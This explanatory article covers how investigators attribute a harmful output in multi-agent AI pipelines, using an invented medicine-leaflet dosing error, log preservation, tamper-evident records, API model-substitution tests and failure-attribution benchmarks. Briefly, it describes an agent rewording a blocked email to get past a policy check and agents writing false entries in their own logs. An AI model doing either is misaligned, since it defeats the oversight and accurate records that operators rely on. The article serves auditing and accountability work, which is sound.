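# Attributing harmful outputs to models, agents and people in multi-agent AI pipelines

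## What it means to attribute a harmful output

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a given result. With AI, this is fairly simple when one person asks one chatbot a question. It is harder when the result comes from a pipeline, a chain or network of language models, software tools and people that together produce a single artifact, such as a report, program or message. Most components of a pipeline are agents, which are language models given a role, instructions and tools. One agent may gather facts and another draft or revise before a person approves the result. If the artifact does harm, many people want to know which contributor to examine. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, lists an operator who needs to know what to repair, an insurer pricing a claim, a regulator, and the supplier whose component is under suspicion.

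These people are asking different questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility to agents and to their principals, the people or organisations they act for. This definition combines two questions that often have different answers (what caused the harm, and who must answer for it) and leaves out a third, who wrote the harmful text.

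### A leaflet with the wrong dose

An invented case shows the difference. A clinic employee wants a leaflet for parents about a child's medicine and briefs a research agent, which runs on model A. The research agent finds the right dose, 50 micrograms per kilogram. A writing agent on model B converts this to milligrams but misplaces the decimal point, writing 0.5 mg per kilogram instead of 0.05. An editing agent, also on model A, rewords the sentence to make it clearer for parents but keeps the number. The employee approves the leaflet, the clinic prints it, and a parent gives a child ten times the proper dose.

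Tenfold dosing errors happen without any AI. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a hospital study of infusion pumps, examined 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and found six decimal errors. Five of them produced a tenfold infusion rate. In one of those, the pump ran at 0.3 mL an hour instead of the prescribed 0.03.

A reader can't see this history in the printed sentence, which reads as if one author wrote it. The editing agent's phrasing replaced the writing agent's, the research note that used micrograms was not printed, and the employee made a decision but wrote none of the words.

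In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) give useful names to part of the problem: the source of the words is "prose provenance" and the source of the content is "idea provenance". Their opening case is a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, which the commercial detector Pangram marked in August 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller admitted using AI. The newspaper's opinion editor replied that the argument was still Druckenmiller's own, but offered no chat logs or other evidence of how the piece came about. A detector that goes by wording can't settle whose argument it was. Even light editing can trigger a detector: Pangram flagged more than half of one collection of human essays after a model had made only minor corrections.

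### Authorship, causation, responsibility

*Authorship* concerns who wrote the passage. The dangerous sentence in the leaflet is most naturally attributed to the editing agent, which chose the wording, though not everyone would accept that. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) describes two conventions that researchers had been using, often without saying so. Traditionally, a text keeps its original author however often it is paraphrased. Under the alternative, the paraphraser becomes the author. In the paper's experiments, ordinary classifiers mostly attributed text rewritten by ChatGPT or PaLM2 to the rewriting model. Those models are old now, but the ambiguity remains. An investigator who tests the leaflet's wording should expect the result "model A", which correctly identifies the source of the phrasing but doesn't show where the 0.5 came from.

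*Causation* concerns which contribution made the harm happen. The usual starting point is a counterfactual test, under which, roughly, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The leaflet would have been safe if the writing agent's conversion had been correct, but the dose would still have been wrong without the editing agent's rewording. The finding therefore moves to the writing agent on model B, and the editing agent is what Du and Chen call a conduit, a participant that faithfully passes on what came from upstream.

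The counterfactual test alone is too broad, though. The overdose also would not have happened if the employee had refused approval or if nobody had asked for a leaflet. Researchers who work on failure attribution (using a run's stored history to find the agent and step responsible for a bad result) therefore look for a decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Asking for a leaflet was not a mistake, so the conversion is the decisive error.

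*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later participant was supposed to catch such mistakes, the paper places the decisive step at the missed check, because the system could still recover until then. In its example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through two steps later, and the paper attributes the failure to the verifier. For the leaflet, this rule changes the attribution again, to the editing agent if its instructions included checking figures, or to the employee if approval was meant to be the check. The rule suits a developer who wants to know what to repair. It also brings a judgment about duty into what looks like a finding of cause, so two investigators with the same record and different rules can name different culprits even if neither has misread it.

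*Responsibility* is about who must answer for the harm. Neither agent can. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal personhood and that any authority it has comes from a person or an organisation. The candidates are therefore the employee, the clinic and perhaps the companies that supplied the agents or the models. Choosing among them requires more than causal facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal link to the outcome, the ability to know and weigh the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The employee's approval meets the causal condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the employee could see the research note and had the training to notice that 0.5 was absurd.

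Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, make the same separation with a case close to this one. A doctor treats a patient with a drug, and the patient dies of it. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor is perhaps not to blame if he or she had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They add that in law the test may be what the doctor ought to have known. Their "degree of responsibility" measures causal contribution, and only their "degree of blame" takes knowledge into account. Neither determines who must answer in the sense used here, and they acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter morally.

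Du and Chen borrow a stricter scheme from the law of negligence and report four findings separately: which duty applied, whether someone breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. Under this scheme, a participant can breach a duty without affecting the outcome, or contribute to the harm without breaking a rule. If the clinic's procedure required the employee to check the leaflet against a reference text and they skipped this, they breached a duty and the breach mattered. If the procedure was to glance at forty leaflets an hour, most of the fault seems to lie with whoever designed it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with robot swarms, uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest the system who absorbs the blame for failures of the wider arrangement. It also warns that requiring a human in the loop may encourage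 rubber-stamping. An approver at the end of a pipeline is clearly at risk of taking the blame in this way.

Sometimes no one person is clearly responsible, even when the facts are known. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and three of them eventually died. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up on earlier reports all contributed. One operator had also grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which were unrelated to safety, and ignored them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a classic example of the "problem of many hands".

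In the leaflet example, the editing agent on model A wrote the sentence, but the writing agent on model B made the decisive error. The clinic must answer for the output, and the employee's share of responsibility depends on what they could and should have checked.

### Levels of attribution

An answer to any of these questions can be more or less specific. "An OpenAI model wrote it" and "the copy that the clinic started at 9:14 wrote it" are both attributions, but evidence for the first may give no support to the second.

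| Level | What a finding names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Which of its models |
| Model family | A developer's line of successive models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini | Which release |
| Version | One exact release | Which of the agents running on it |
| Agent | A model in a particular role, with its instructions and tools | Which running copy |
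| Instance | One running copy, with its own context and history | On whose behalf it ran |
| Operator | The person or organisation that set the agent running and gave it its task | Whether that party must answer for the harm |

The text of an output can carry evidence of which model wrote it, down to the version, because differently trained models have different habits of wording. This evidence gets weaker as the attribution gets more specific. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, scored the same answers at three levels and found that the best detector named the right developer for 59.9% of texts, the right family (Claude Opus, for example, not just Claude) for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, likewise found attribution harder between related models than between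 unrelated ones.

Identifying the agent behind an output is a different kind of problem from identifying the model version. In the leaflet case, the research agent and the editing agent both run on model A. A perfect test for model A would confirm that model A worded the sentence, but it could not distinguish an agent that found the correct dose from one that passed on the wrong dose. Otsuka and colleagues make the general point that two deployments of the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) have one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently in use. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model can't distinguish such agents either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its scheme for agent identity, but agents built on the same release share it.

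An agent's role might itself leave a trace in its output. *Forty Questions* (2026), which tested whether models could be recognised from one-word answers, offers indirect evidence. Fourteen models were still recognised more than nine times in ten after being given a generic system prompt or a made-up persona, which suggests that the trace belongs mostly to the model. However, the persona was a single line about a friendly assistant called Ava, and an editing agent with three pages of house style might well write differently from a research agent. It is therefore safer to treat a model-level match as evidence about an agent only if no other agent in the pipeline used that model.

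Instances of a single configuration raise the same problem, since one configuration can run as thousands of instances at once. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), a proposal for agent credentials, defines an instance as the running software and model together with its own state, memory and history of interaction, so a copied agent is a new instance from the moment of copying. If the clinic ran ten instances of its editing agent in parallel, nobody could tell from the wording which one had handled the leaflet. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early proposal for identifiers, therefore gives each identifier two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to each instance.

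A harmful output can also be attributed to the operator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for the means to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation", but ordinary login data is often not enough to establish this. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys, so a log entry may show only the key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a survey of missing technical supports, adds that a standard login token cannot connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. In some cases, a billing record may identify the operator before the model is known.

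### Three evidence situations

How far an investigator gets depends heavily on what has been kept from the run. In the best case, the investigator has a working copy of the pipeline and a full execution record, which is the stored sequence of prompts, messages, tool calls, results and approvals. Chen and colleagues built their collection of failures with both, so that an investigator can test what would have happened if an agent had received different input. For the leaflet, that means restarting from the writing agent's step with the conversion corrected and checking the final output. Du and Chen caution that even then, a rerun is exact only if someone has fixed the model weights, the serving software and the environment. If a vendor hosts the model, the investigator has to repeat the rerun many times and report a statistical result.

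More often the record is partial or doubtful. Suppose the clinic's log holds what each agent produced but not what each received, and the research agent's output is missing. The log shows that the writing agent produced 0.5 mg, but nobody can tell whether that agent converted wrongly or copied a wrong figure from upstream. Chen and colleagues looked at 184 failures in an earlier collection that kept only outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. A log that looks complete can also be doubtful, though this hardly matters until money or guilt depends on it. Du and Chen observe that developers keep logs for debugging, and that such logs don't establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arose or whether any are missing.

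In the worst case, only the artifact is left. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that copying the text into an email or a report is enough to break its link to the record. The printed leaflet may still support a finding about authorship, but not one about causation, because it doesn't contain the correct dose from the research note, the one fact that would expose the conversion error.

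Whether a full record is available depends largely on who ran the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first, the organisation can have a full record if it plans ahead to keep one. In the others, somebody with reasons not to hand it over probably holds part of the record.

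### Closed and open sets

How to read an attribution result also depends on whether the method is closed-set or open-set. Closed-set attribution assumes that the true author is on a known list of candidates and picks the best match. Modarres and colleagues say that most earlier work on recognising models takes this form. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent closed-set method, which learns what text from each model family is typically like and chooses the family under which the passage is most probable. Open-set attribution allows for the possibility that the author is not on the list.

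A closed-set method always names one of its candidates, even when none of them produced the text. If the employee had pasted the dosing sentence from some other chatbot, a method choosing between model A and model B would still choose one of them, perhaps with high confidence. One remedy is to allow the answer "unknown". *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), a study of generated images, describes earlier image research that does this. Another remedy is to test a single model instead of comparing several. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025), a study of generated code, tests whether most of a set of samples came from one target model, but a leaflet provides only one short text.

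The record is usually enough to establish whether the set is closed. The set is closed if a trustworthy configuration file shows that only models A and B ran and a log shows what the employee typed or pasted. If the printed leaflet is the only evidence, the set is open, even if the method is built for a closed set.

### The order of work

An investigator first secures and checks the execution record, because its condition determines which other methods are available. If the record is reliable, the investigator looks for the agent and step where things seem to have gone wrong, tests that suspicion by rerunning the pipeline and, where several contributions mattered, divides the cause among them. Where the record is missing or unreliable, the investigator has to work from the text. They can try to identify the model behind a passage, look for places where the author changes, and check for marks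 that operators built into their agents' output in advance. These findings vary a good deal in strength, so somebody has to combine them and state how sure the result is. Investigations of real agent incidents give some idea of how much of this is possible outside the laboratory. The question of who must answer for the output comes last, because it also depends on duties that can't be established from logs or tests of wording.

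## Preserving and checking the execution record

Execution records don't last long by themselves. Logging software overwrites old entries, vendors retire model versions, and people who hear about a failure tend to correct the prompt that caused it, which erases the original. An investigator therefore preserves the record before interpreting it.

### First steps

The most urgent step is to stop deletion, so someone at the clinic switches off automatic log deletion and tells staff not to change the agents' instructions, memory or configuration. The companies that host models A and B may have their own copies of the requests and answers. How long they keep them depends on the product, the account settings and the contract, and under some arrangements they keep nothing. The clinic should check the terms that applied on the day of the run and ask each vendor in writing to preserve whatever remains.

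The investigator then copies every party's records, even where they overlap. The clinic's log has each request as the clinic's software wrote it, and the vendor's log has the request as it arrived. If the two differ, either a program in between changed the request or somebody edited a log.

The investigator also needs the exact model versions and settings, because a replay with different ones tests a different pipeline. A model name is often an alias, which the vendor can later point to a newer release. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging agents, has separate fields for the model that a program requested (such as "gpt-4") and the model that answered (such as "gpt-4-0613"). The investigator needs the name of the model that answered. The settings include the agent's standing instructions, the limit on output length and the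 temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

Finally, the investigator measures how far each machine's clock is from a common reference and records the difference, leaving the original timestamps unchanged. Without this step, events can appear in the wrong order. Suppose the editing agent finishes at 9:30 and the employee approves the leaflet at 9:31, but the approval system's clock is three minutes slow. The log then shows the approval at 9:28, before the agent had finished editing.

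### A minimum record

Besides each step's output and time, a record needs seven fields if it is to support attribution.

| Field | Question it answers | The leaflet case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full context the model received | What did the agent have in front of it? | The writing agent may have converted wrongly or copied a wrong figure |
| Model and exact version | Which model produced the step, and what must a replay run? | A replay on a newer model B may convert correctly, so the error can't be reproduced |
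| Agent and instance identifier | Which role, and which running copy? | The research and editing agents both appear as "model A" |
| Parent step | Which earlier output did this step build on? | If there were three drafts, nobody knows which one the editing agent received |
| Tool call and result | What came in from outside, and what did the agent do there? | The 50 micrograms may come from a reference text or from the model's memory |
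| Credential used | Under whose authority did the step run? | Nothing connects the run to the employee who ordered it |
| Human approval | Who approved which version? | The employee may have approved the final wording or an earlier draft |

A single missing field can make it impossible to tell from a record whether a rule was followed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by checking a rule against a record, with three possible results: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If none of the relevant entries contains a field that the rule depends on, the third result follows, however many events the log holds. For example, a clinic may require an employee to approve the final text. If the approval entry doesn't identify the version, even a log with ten thousand entries can't show whether the employee followed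 the rule.

The record should also include failed attempts. In an example from *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, the run looks ordinary, even though the agent may have been trying to get around the policy. Missing entries are also ambiguous. If the clinic's log has no entry for a check of the figures, perhaps nobody checked them, or perhaps the software didn't log checks. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase could help separate these cases, but they leave the problem open.

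The full context is the most valuable field and the most awkward to keep, because at a clinic it may contain patients' details. The same paper acknowledges that detailed records can conflict with privacy rules requiring organisations to hold as little personal data as possible. It mentions redaction, restricted access and encryption as possible solutions, but doesn't show which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

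### Log formats and agent identifiers

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation, usually with a pointer to the operation that started it. The conventions for generative AI add standard fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to, and the model settings. These cover much of the minimum record, but recording the messages a model receives is "opt-in", so software that follows the defaults leaves them out. A clinic with default settings would know when the writing agent ran, which model it used and how many tokens (word fragments) it processed, but wouldn't have a record of the dose it was given.

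OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may differ from the actual provider, because many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format and logging software may identify the provider by that format. The field names are not final. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21, 2026. Older logging software keeps its old field names unless someone switches it to the new ones, so two agents in one pipeline may record the same fact under different names.

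A second tradition treats the record as a graph. PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, has three kinds of node: entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents, which in PROV include people. In the leaflet case, the writing agent is responsible for the conversion, an activity that used the research note and generated the draft. An investigator can follow these links back from the printed sentence to the note.

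Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended PROV with nodes for prompts, responses, tool runs and model calls. They designed it around a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent chooses print settings layer by layer and each decision affects the next. Researchers can query the graph to find where a wrong value originated and which later outputs it reached. The first implementation stores only an identifier and a name for each agent, though the design allows for more. The record would therefore not show a change to an agent's tools between two runs, unless someone had recorded the versions separately.

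According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, PROV readily expresses that one item used, generated or was derived from another, but has no direct way to express that one item supports or contradicts another. The clinic's graph would correctly link the draft to the research note but would not show that 0.5 mg contradicts 50 micrograms, so somebody has to compare the contents.

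All these formats depend on each agent having a reliable identifier. The clinic could tell its ten editing agents apart using the two-part identifiers that Chan and co-authors proposed in *IDs for AI Systems*, if every log entry included both parts. An identifier doesn't establish who gave the agent its task. Signed delegation tokens can record that, but Nian and colleagues point out that the leading proposal for them covers only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent did afterwards.

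### Making alterations visible

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can change 0.5 to 0.05 after the overdose, and the entry itself won't show the change. *Auditable Agents* ranks protection against this on four levels: none, append-only storage (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash chaining, and signing.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, in effect a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct two texts with the same hash. Chaining uses this as follows:

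1. The logging software hashes the first entry, the research note, and stores the result, *h*₁.
2. It joins *h*₁ to the second entry, the draft with the wrong dose, and hashes the two together to get *h*₂.
3. It joins *h*₂ to the third entry and hashes again, and so on to the end of the log.

If someone later corrects the dose in the second entry, the entry no longer produces *h*₂. They can replace *h*₂, but then *h*₃ and every later hash are wrong.

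A forger with full control of the log can recompute the whole chain, so the software signs entries with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, but only someone with the private key can produce valid ones. If the clinic holds the private key, it can still rewrite its own log and sign it again. It can also remove the last few entries, since a shortened chain is still consistent. Sending the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals makes both changes detectable, because the altered log no longer matches the hash that the outside party holds.

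Logging tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a call to a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. The same research group built the program, and the paper doesn't include a complete audit of a working system, so the result is evidence that such logging is practical, but not that it settles disputes.

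Neither technique can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the approval system records "employee reviewed the leaflet" whenever someone clicks a button, the chain will preserve that sentence even if the employee never opened the file. An agent that can write its own log entries can write false ones, and an event that nobody logged doesn't break the chain.

A stricter design can narrow this gap. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves, for programs in its own framework, that each approval of a proposed action adds exactly one entry to the log, with the correct action and time. A rejection adds an entry that also includes the rule behind it. The log and the decisions can't diverge because the same step produces both. The guarantee applies only within the framework, so it covers the system's approval of the leaflet, but not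 whether the dose was safe or whether anyone had read the leaflet.

### How intact records mislead

A log can pass every integrity check and still point to the wrong contributor, often because agents share credentials. If the clinic's agents all use one access key, the vendor's log records them all under one name. The investigator can sometimes still tell them apart. OpenTelemetry's conventions include an identifier for each response, and if the clinic stored that identifier next to the agent's own, the investigator can match each of the vendor's entries to an agent. Matching by time alone is much less reliable when several agents are running at once.

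Summarised context is harder to notice. Models can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so agent software often replaces older messages with a summary. Suppose the software shortens the research note to "dose: 50, see reference" before the writing agent sees it, and the agent guesses the wrong unit. The clinic's log still has the full note and the wrong draft, so a reviewer would naturally conclude that the agent had the unit and converted it badly. The record therefore has to contain the exact request sent to the model, not a conversation history reassembled later, and a separate entry for the summarising step.

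Records can also be split between companies. If the clinic buys its research agent from a supplier, the clinic may have only the finished note, while the supplier has the searches behind it. Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint finding when each party holds only part of the record as an unsolved problem. As a precaution, the companies can agree in the contract on a shared run identifier and a minimum storage period, so that their records can at least be matched.

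### When the API serves a different model

Most pipelines reach their models through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns an answer. The log contains the model name the clinic requested or the one the server returned, but neither proves which model ran. If the server used a cheaper substitute for model B, the clinic could blame model B's developer for another model's error.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. They tested 24 endpoints (each is one model offered by one service) from three resellers, using a form of fingerprinting that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model or version from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled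 GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so chance errors can't account for eleven mismatches.

An endpoint can match the right model and still perform much worse than the official one. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 83.82% for Google's own endpoint. That difference would matter more to a clinic than the model's name, and the study couldn't establish what caused it.

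Fingerprinting needs a library of known models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask a narrower question: do two endpoints produce answers with the same probabilities? In their main experiments they take 25 prompts and collect an average of ten answers to each from the suspect endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. They score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they agree, and then calculate

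*D* = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the suspect set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To judge whether *D* is larger than chance would explain, the tester can pool the answers, divide them at random into two sets many times, and see how often a random division gives a value at least as large.

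With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It detected every complete replacement of one model by another, except between related Llama models, where power fell to about 75% in some cases. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Failing the test doesn't prove fraud, since compression or a faulty setting can also cause a failure.

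A provider could also replace the model on only some requests, which is much harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how improbable it is under the claimed model. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, but these differences tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers whose scores are still extreme and compares that count with what honest configurations produce.

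With 10% of 200 requests replaced, *API-TAIL* had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Under the same conditions, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had zero power. So did an adapted rank test, which compares one answer from the API with about 100 from a local copy of the model (*DiFR*, 2025). But *API-TAIL* also failed in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform. Its power there was only 0.07, even with a quarter of requests replaced.

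These tests describe an endpoint at the time of the test, but an investigator usually wants to know about an earlier day, so regular monitoring helps. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities each model gave for its next token. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of the four companies they asked about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method requires endpoints to return these probabilities, and fewer than a quarter of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, do.

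Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by using prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model alters which one it favors. Both methods detect that something changed but not what. The cause may be innocent. The same paper cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

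If the clinic has no monitoring data from the day of the leaflet, it has only its stored answers. Gao and colleagues' test is poorly suited to these because it needs repeated answers to the same prompts. A method like *API-TAIL* needs only one answer per prompt, so it could in principle score old answers, but it would have to be recalibrated for the clinic's kind of text. It also requires the claimed model's weights, which are unavailable for most commercial models. Even a clear result would apply only to the batch as a whole, not to a single request. If the provider used a different model for one request in ten, the claimed model may well have handled the request that produced the 0.5.

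## Finding the responsible agent and step from the record

Once the record has been preserved and checked, the investigator can begin failure attribution, the search for the responsible agent and step. The leaflet's log has four steps, and a careful person could read it in minutes. Other logs have a hundred steps or more, so in most studies a language model, called a judge, reads the log.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

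Both definitions in use describe a run in which one agent acts at each step and the outcome *Z* is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded.

The more common target is the decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as a formula, in which everything after a corrected step *i* unfolds afresh:

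decisive step = the smallest *i* such that correcting step *i* gives *Z* = 0

Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. They take the run up to step *t* and consider every way in which it could feasibly have continued:

inevitable step = the smallest *t* such that every feasible continuation after step *t* gives *Z* = 1

In the leaflet pipeline, the two can name different steps.

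| Step | What happened | Would correcting this step have made the leaflet safe? | Could a later step still have made it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The research agent found 50 micrograms | There was nothing to correct | Yes |
| 2 | The writing agent wrote 0.5 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The editing agent kept 0.5 mg | Yes, if its task included checking figures | Yes |
| 4 | The employee approved the leaflet | Yes | No |

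The decisive error is still the conversion at step 2, but failure became inevitable only at step 4, when the employee approved the leaflet.

The second answer depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". The editing agent might have noticed the wrong dose by luck, even if nobody had told it to check figures. If lucky catches count, almost no failure is inevitable until the last step, and investigators will nearly always attribute the failure to whoever approved the result. Chen and colleagues' rule about missed checks avoids this because it applies only to participants whose role includes checking. If nobody at the clinic had that role, failure was inevitable from step 2 and the definitions agree.

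The first definition has a gap too, because it doesn't specify how often a corrected run must succeed. Language models are partly random, so a corrected run might succeed only some of the time. Rerunning the pipeline can measure the success rate, but a judge that only reads the log has to guess it.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems, and is the collection without inputs that Chen and colleagues criticised. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and 58 come from hand-designed systems, chiefly Magentic-One. The tasks are research and reasoning questions with known answers. The logs average 8.7 steps for the automatically assembled teams and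 51.6 for the hand-designed systems, according to *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Experts labelled each Who&When log with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason, and settled their differences over several rounds. They did not rerun the systems, so the labels are informed opinions, based on the logs, about what a correction would have achieved. Chen and colleagues measured how much such opinions differ on their own set of 220 failures. Agreement between their experts' first independent labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These experts had the full inputs, which Who&When lacks.

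Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a judge:

- *All at once*: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- *Step by step*: the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first that it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again, until one step remains.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. All-at-once judging was better at finding the agent, and step-by-step judging was better at finding the step. The best step result was about the same as random guessing, which Liao and colleagues put at 19.1% on the short logs and 4.2% on the long ones. That works out at about 14% over the whole collection.

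### How later methods work

Training might improve a judge, but it requires labelled failures, and experts are slow to label them. *AgenTracer* obtains labels without experts by replaying failed runs with changes, to find out which change makes them succeed, and by inserting faults into runs. To insert a fault in the leaflet example, a researcher could take a good run, change 0.05 to 0.5 in the writing agent's draft, and record the label "writing agent, step 2". *AgenTracer* uses the resulting collection, TracerTraj, to train a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

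*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains only failures caused by inserted errors. To build it, researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then inserted an error. They kept a run only if it then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes.

Inserted faults may not resemble natural ones, though. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help a judge guess the label. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural failures, it found that a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, but only because it did better on the inserted failures. It did worse on the natural ones. Such a classifier can't follow an error through a run, so it was probably detecting something odd about the inserted text.

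FAMAS, a method by Ge and co-authors, is based on spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique. Programmers run many tests and record which lines of code each one uses. A line that appears in most failing tests and few passing ones is suspect. FAMAS reruns a failed task many times and compares the logs in a similar way. Suppose the clinic reruns its pipeline twenty times and gets six dangerous leaflets. If "0.5 mg" appears in the writing agent's draft in all six and in none of the fourteen safe runs, the conversion is the obvious suspect. The editing agent's rewording is not suspect, because it occurs in all twenty runs. The method requires a working pipeline, someone who can tell which results are wrong, and an error that recurs. If the writing agent misplaces a decimal point once in a thousand conversions, twenty reruns will probably all be safe.

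DCFA builds a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means that the first led to the second. A model lists everything in the log that looks even slightly wrong, then compares steps in pairs. It draws an arrow only if the first step came earlier, the second would not have happened without it, and the first was enough to make the second plausible. In the leaflet log, the link from the wrong draft to the wrong edited sentence passes all three tests. The link from the research note to the wrong draft fails the third, because the note's correct dose doesn't make an incorrect one plausible, so DCFA traces the error back to the writing agent and no further.

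After choosing a first suspect, DCFA searches along the arrows in both directions for a better one. A model writes a corrected version of every step and simulates the outcome with only the first *i* steps corrected. If *S*(*i*) is the similarity between that outcome and the right answer, step *i* receives a score of

Δ*S*(*i*) = *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1)

In one log, the first suspect was step 9, where the coordinating agent passed on incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle that a web-browsing agent had returned at step 8. The search then moved to step 12, where a third agent had made up a solution, because correcting that step helped most. The pipeline is not actually rerun, and the later steps keep their original wording. In the leaflet case, the editing agent's sentence would therefore still contain 0.5 mg, and the model would have to imagine the correction's effect on it.

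Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, traces how errors spread. It starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. A model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on or changed it, and where someone corrected it. EMFA separately looks for loops, in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Each search produces at most two candidates, and the model finally assesses which repair would have saved the run. Removing the loop search lowered step accuracy on the short logs from 50.0% to 33.3%, and removing the search for spreading errors lowered it on the long logs from 32.8% to 1.7%.

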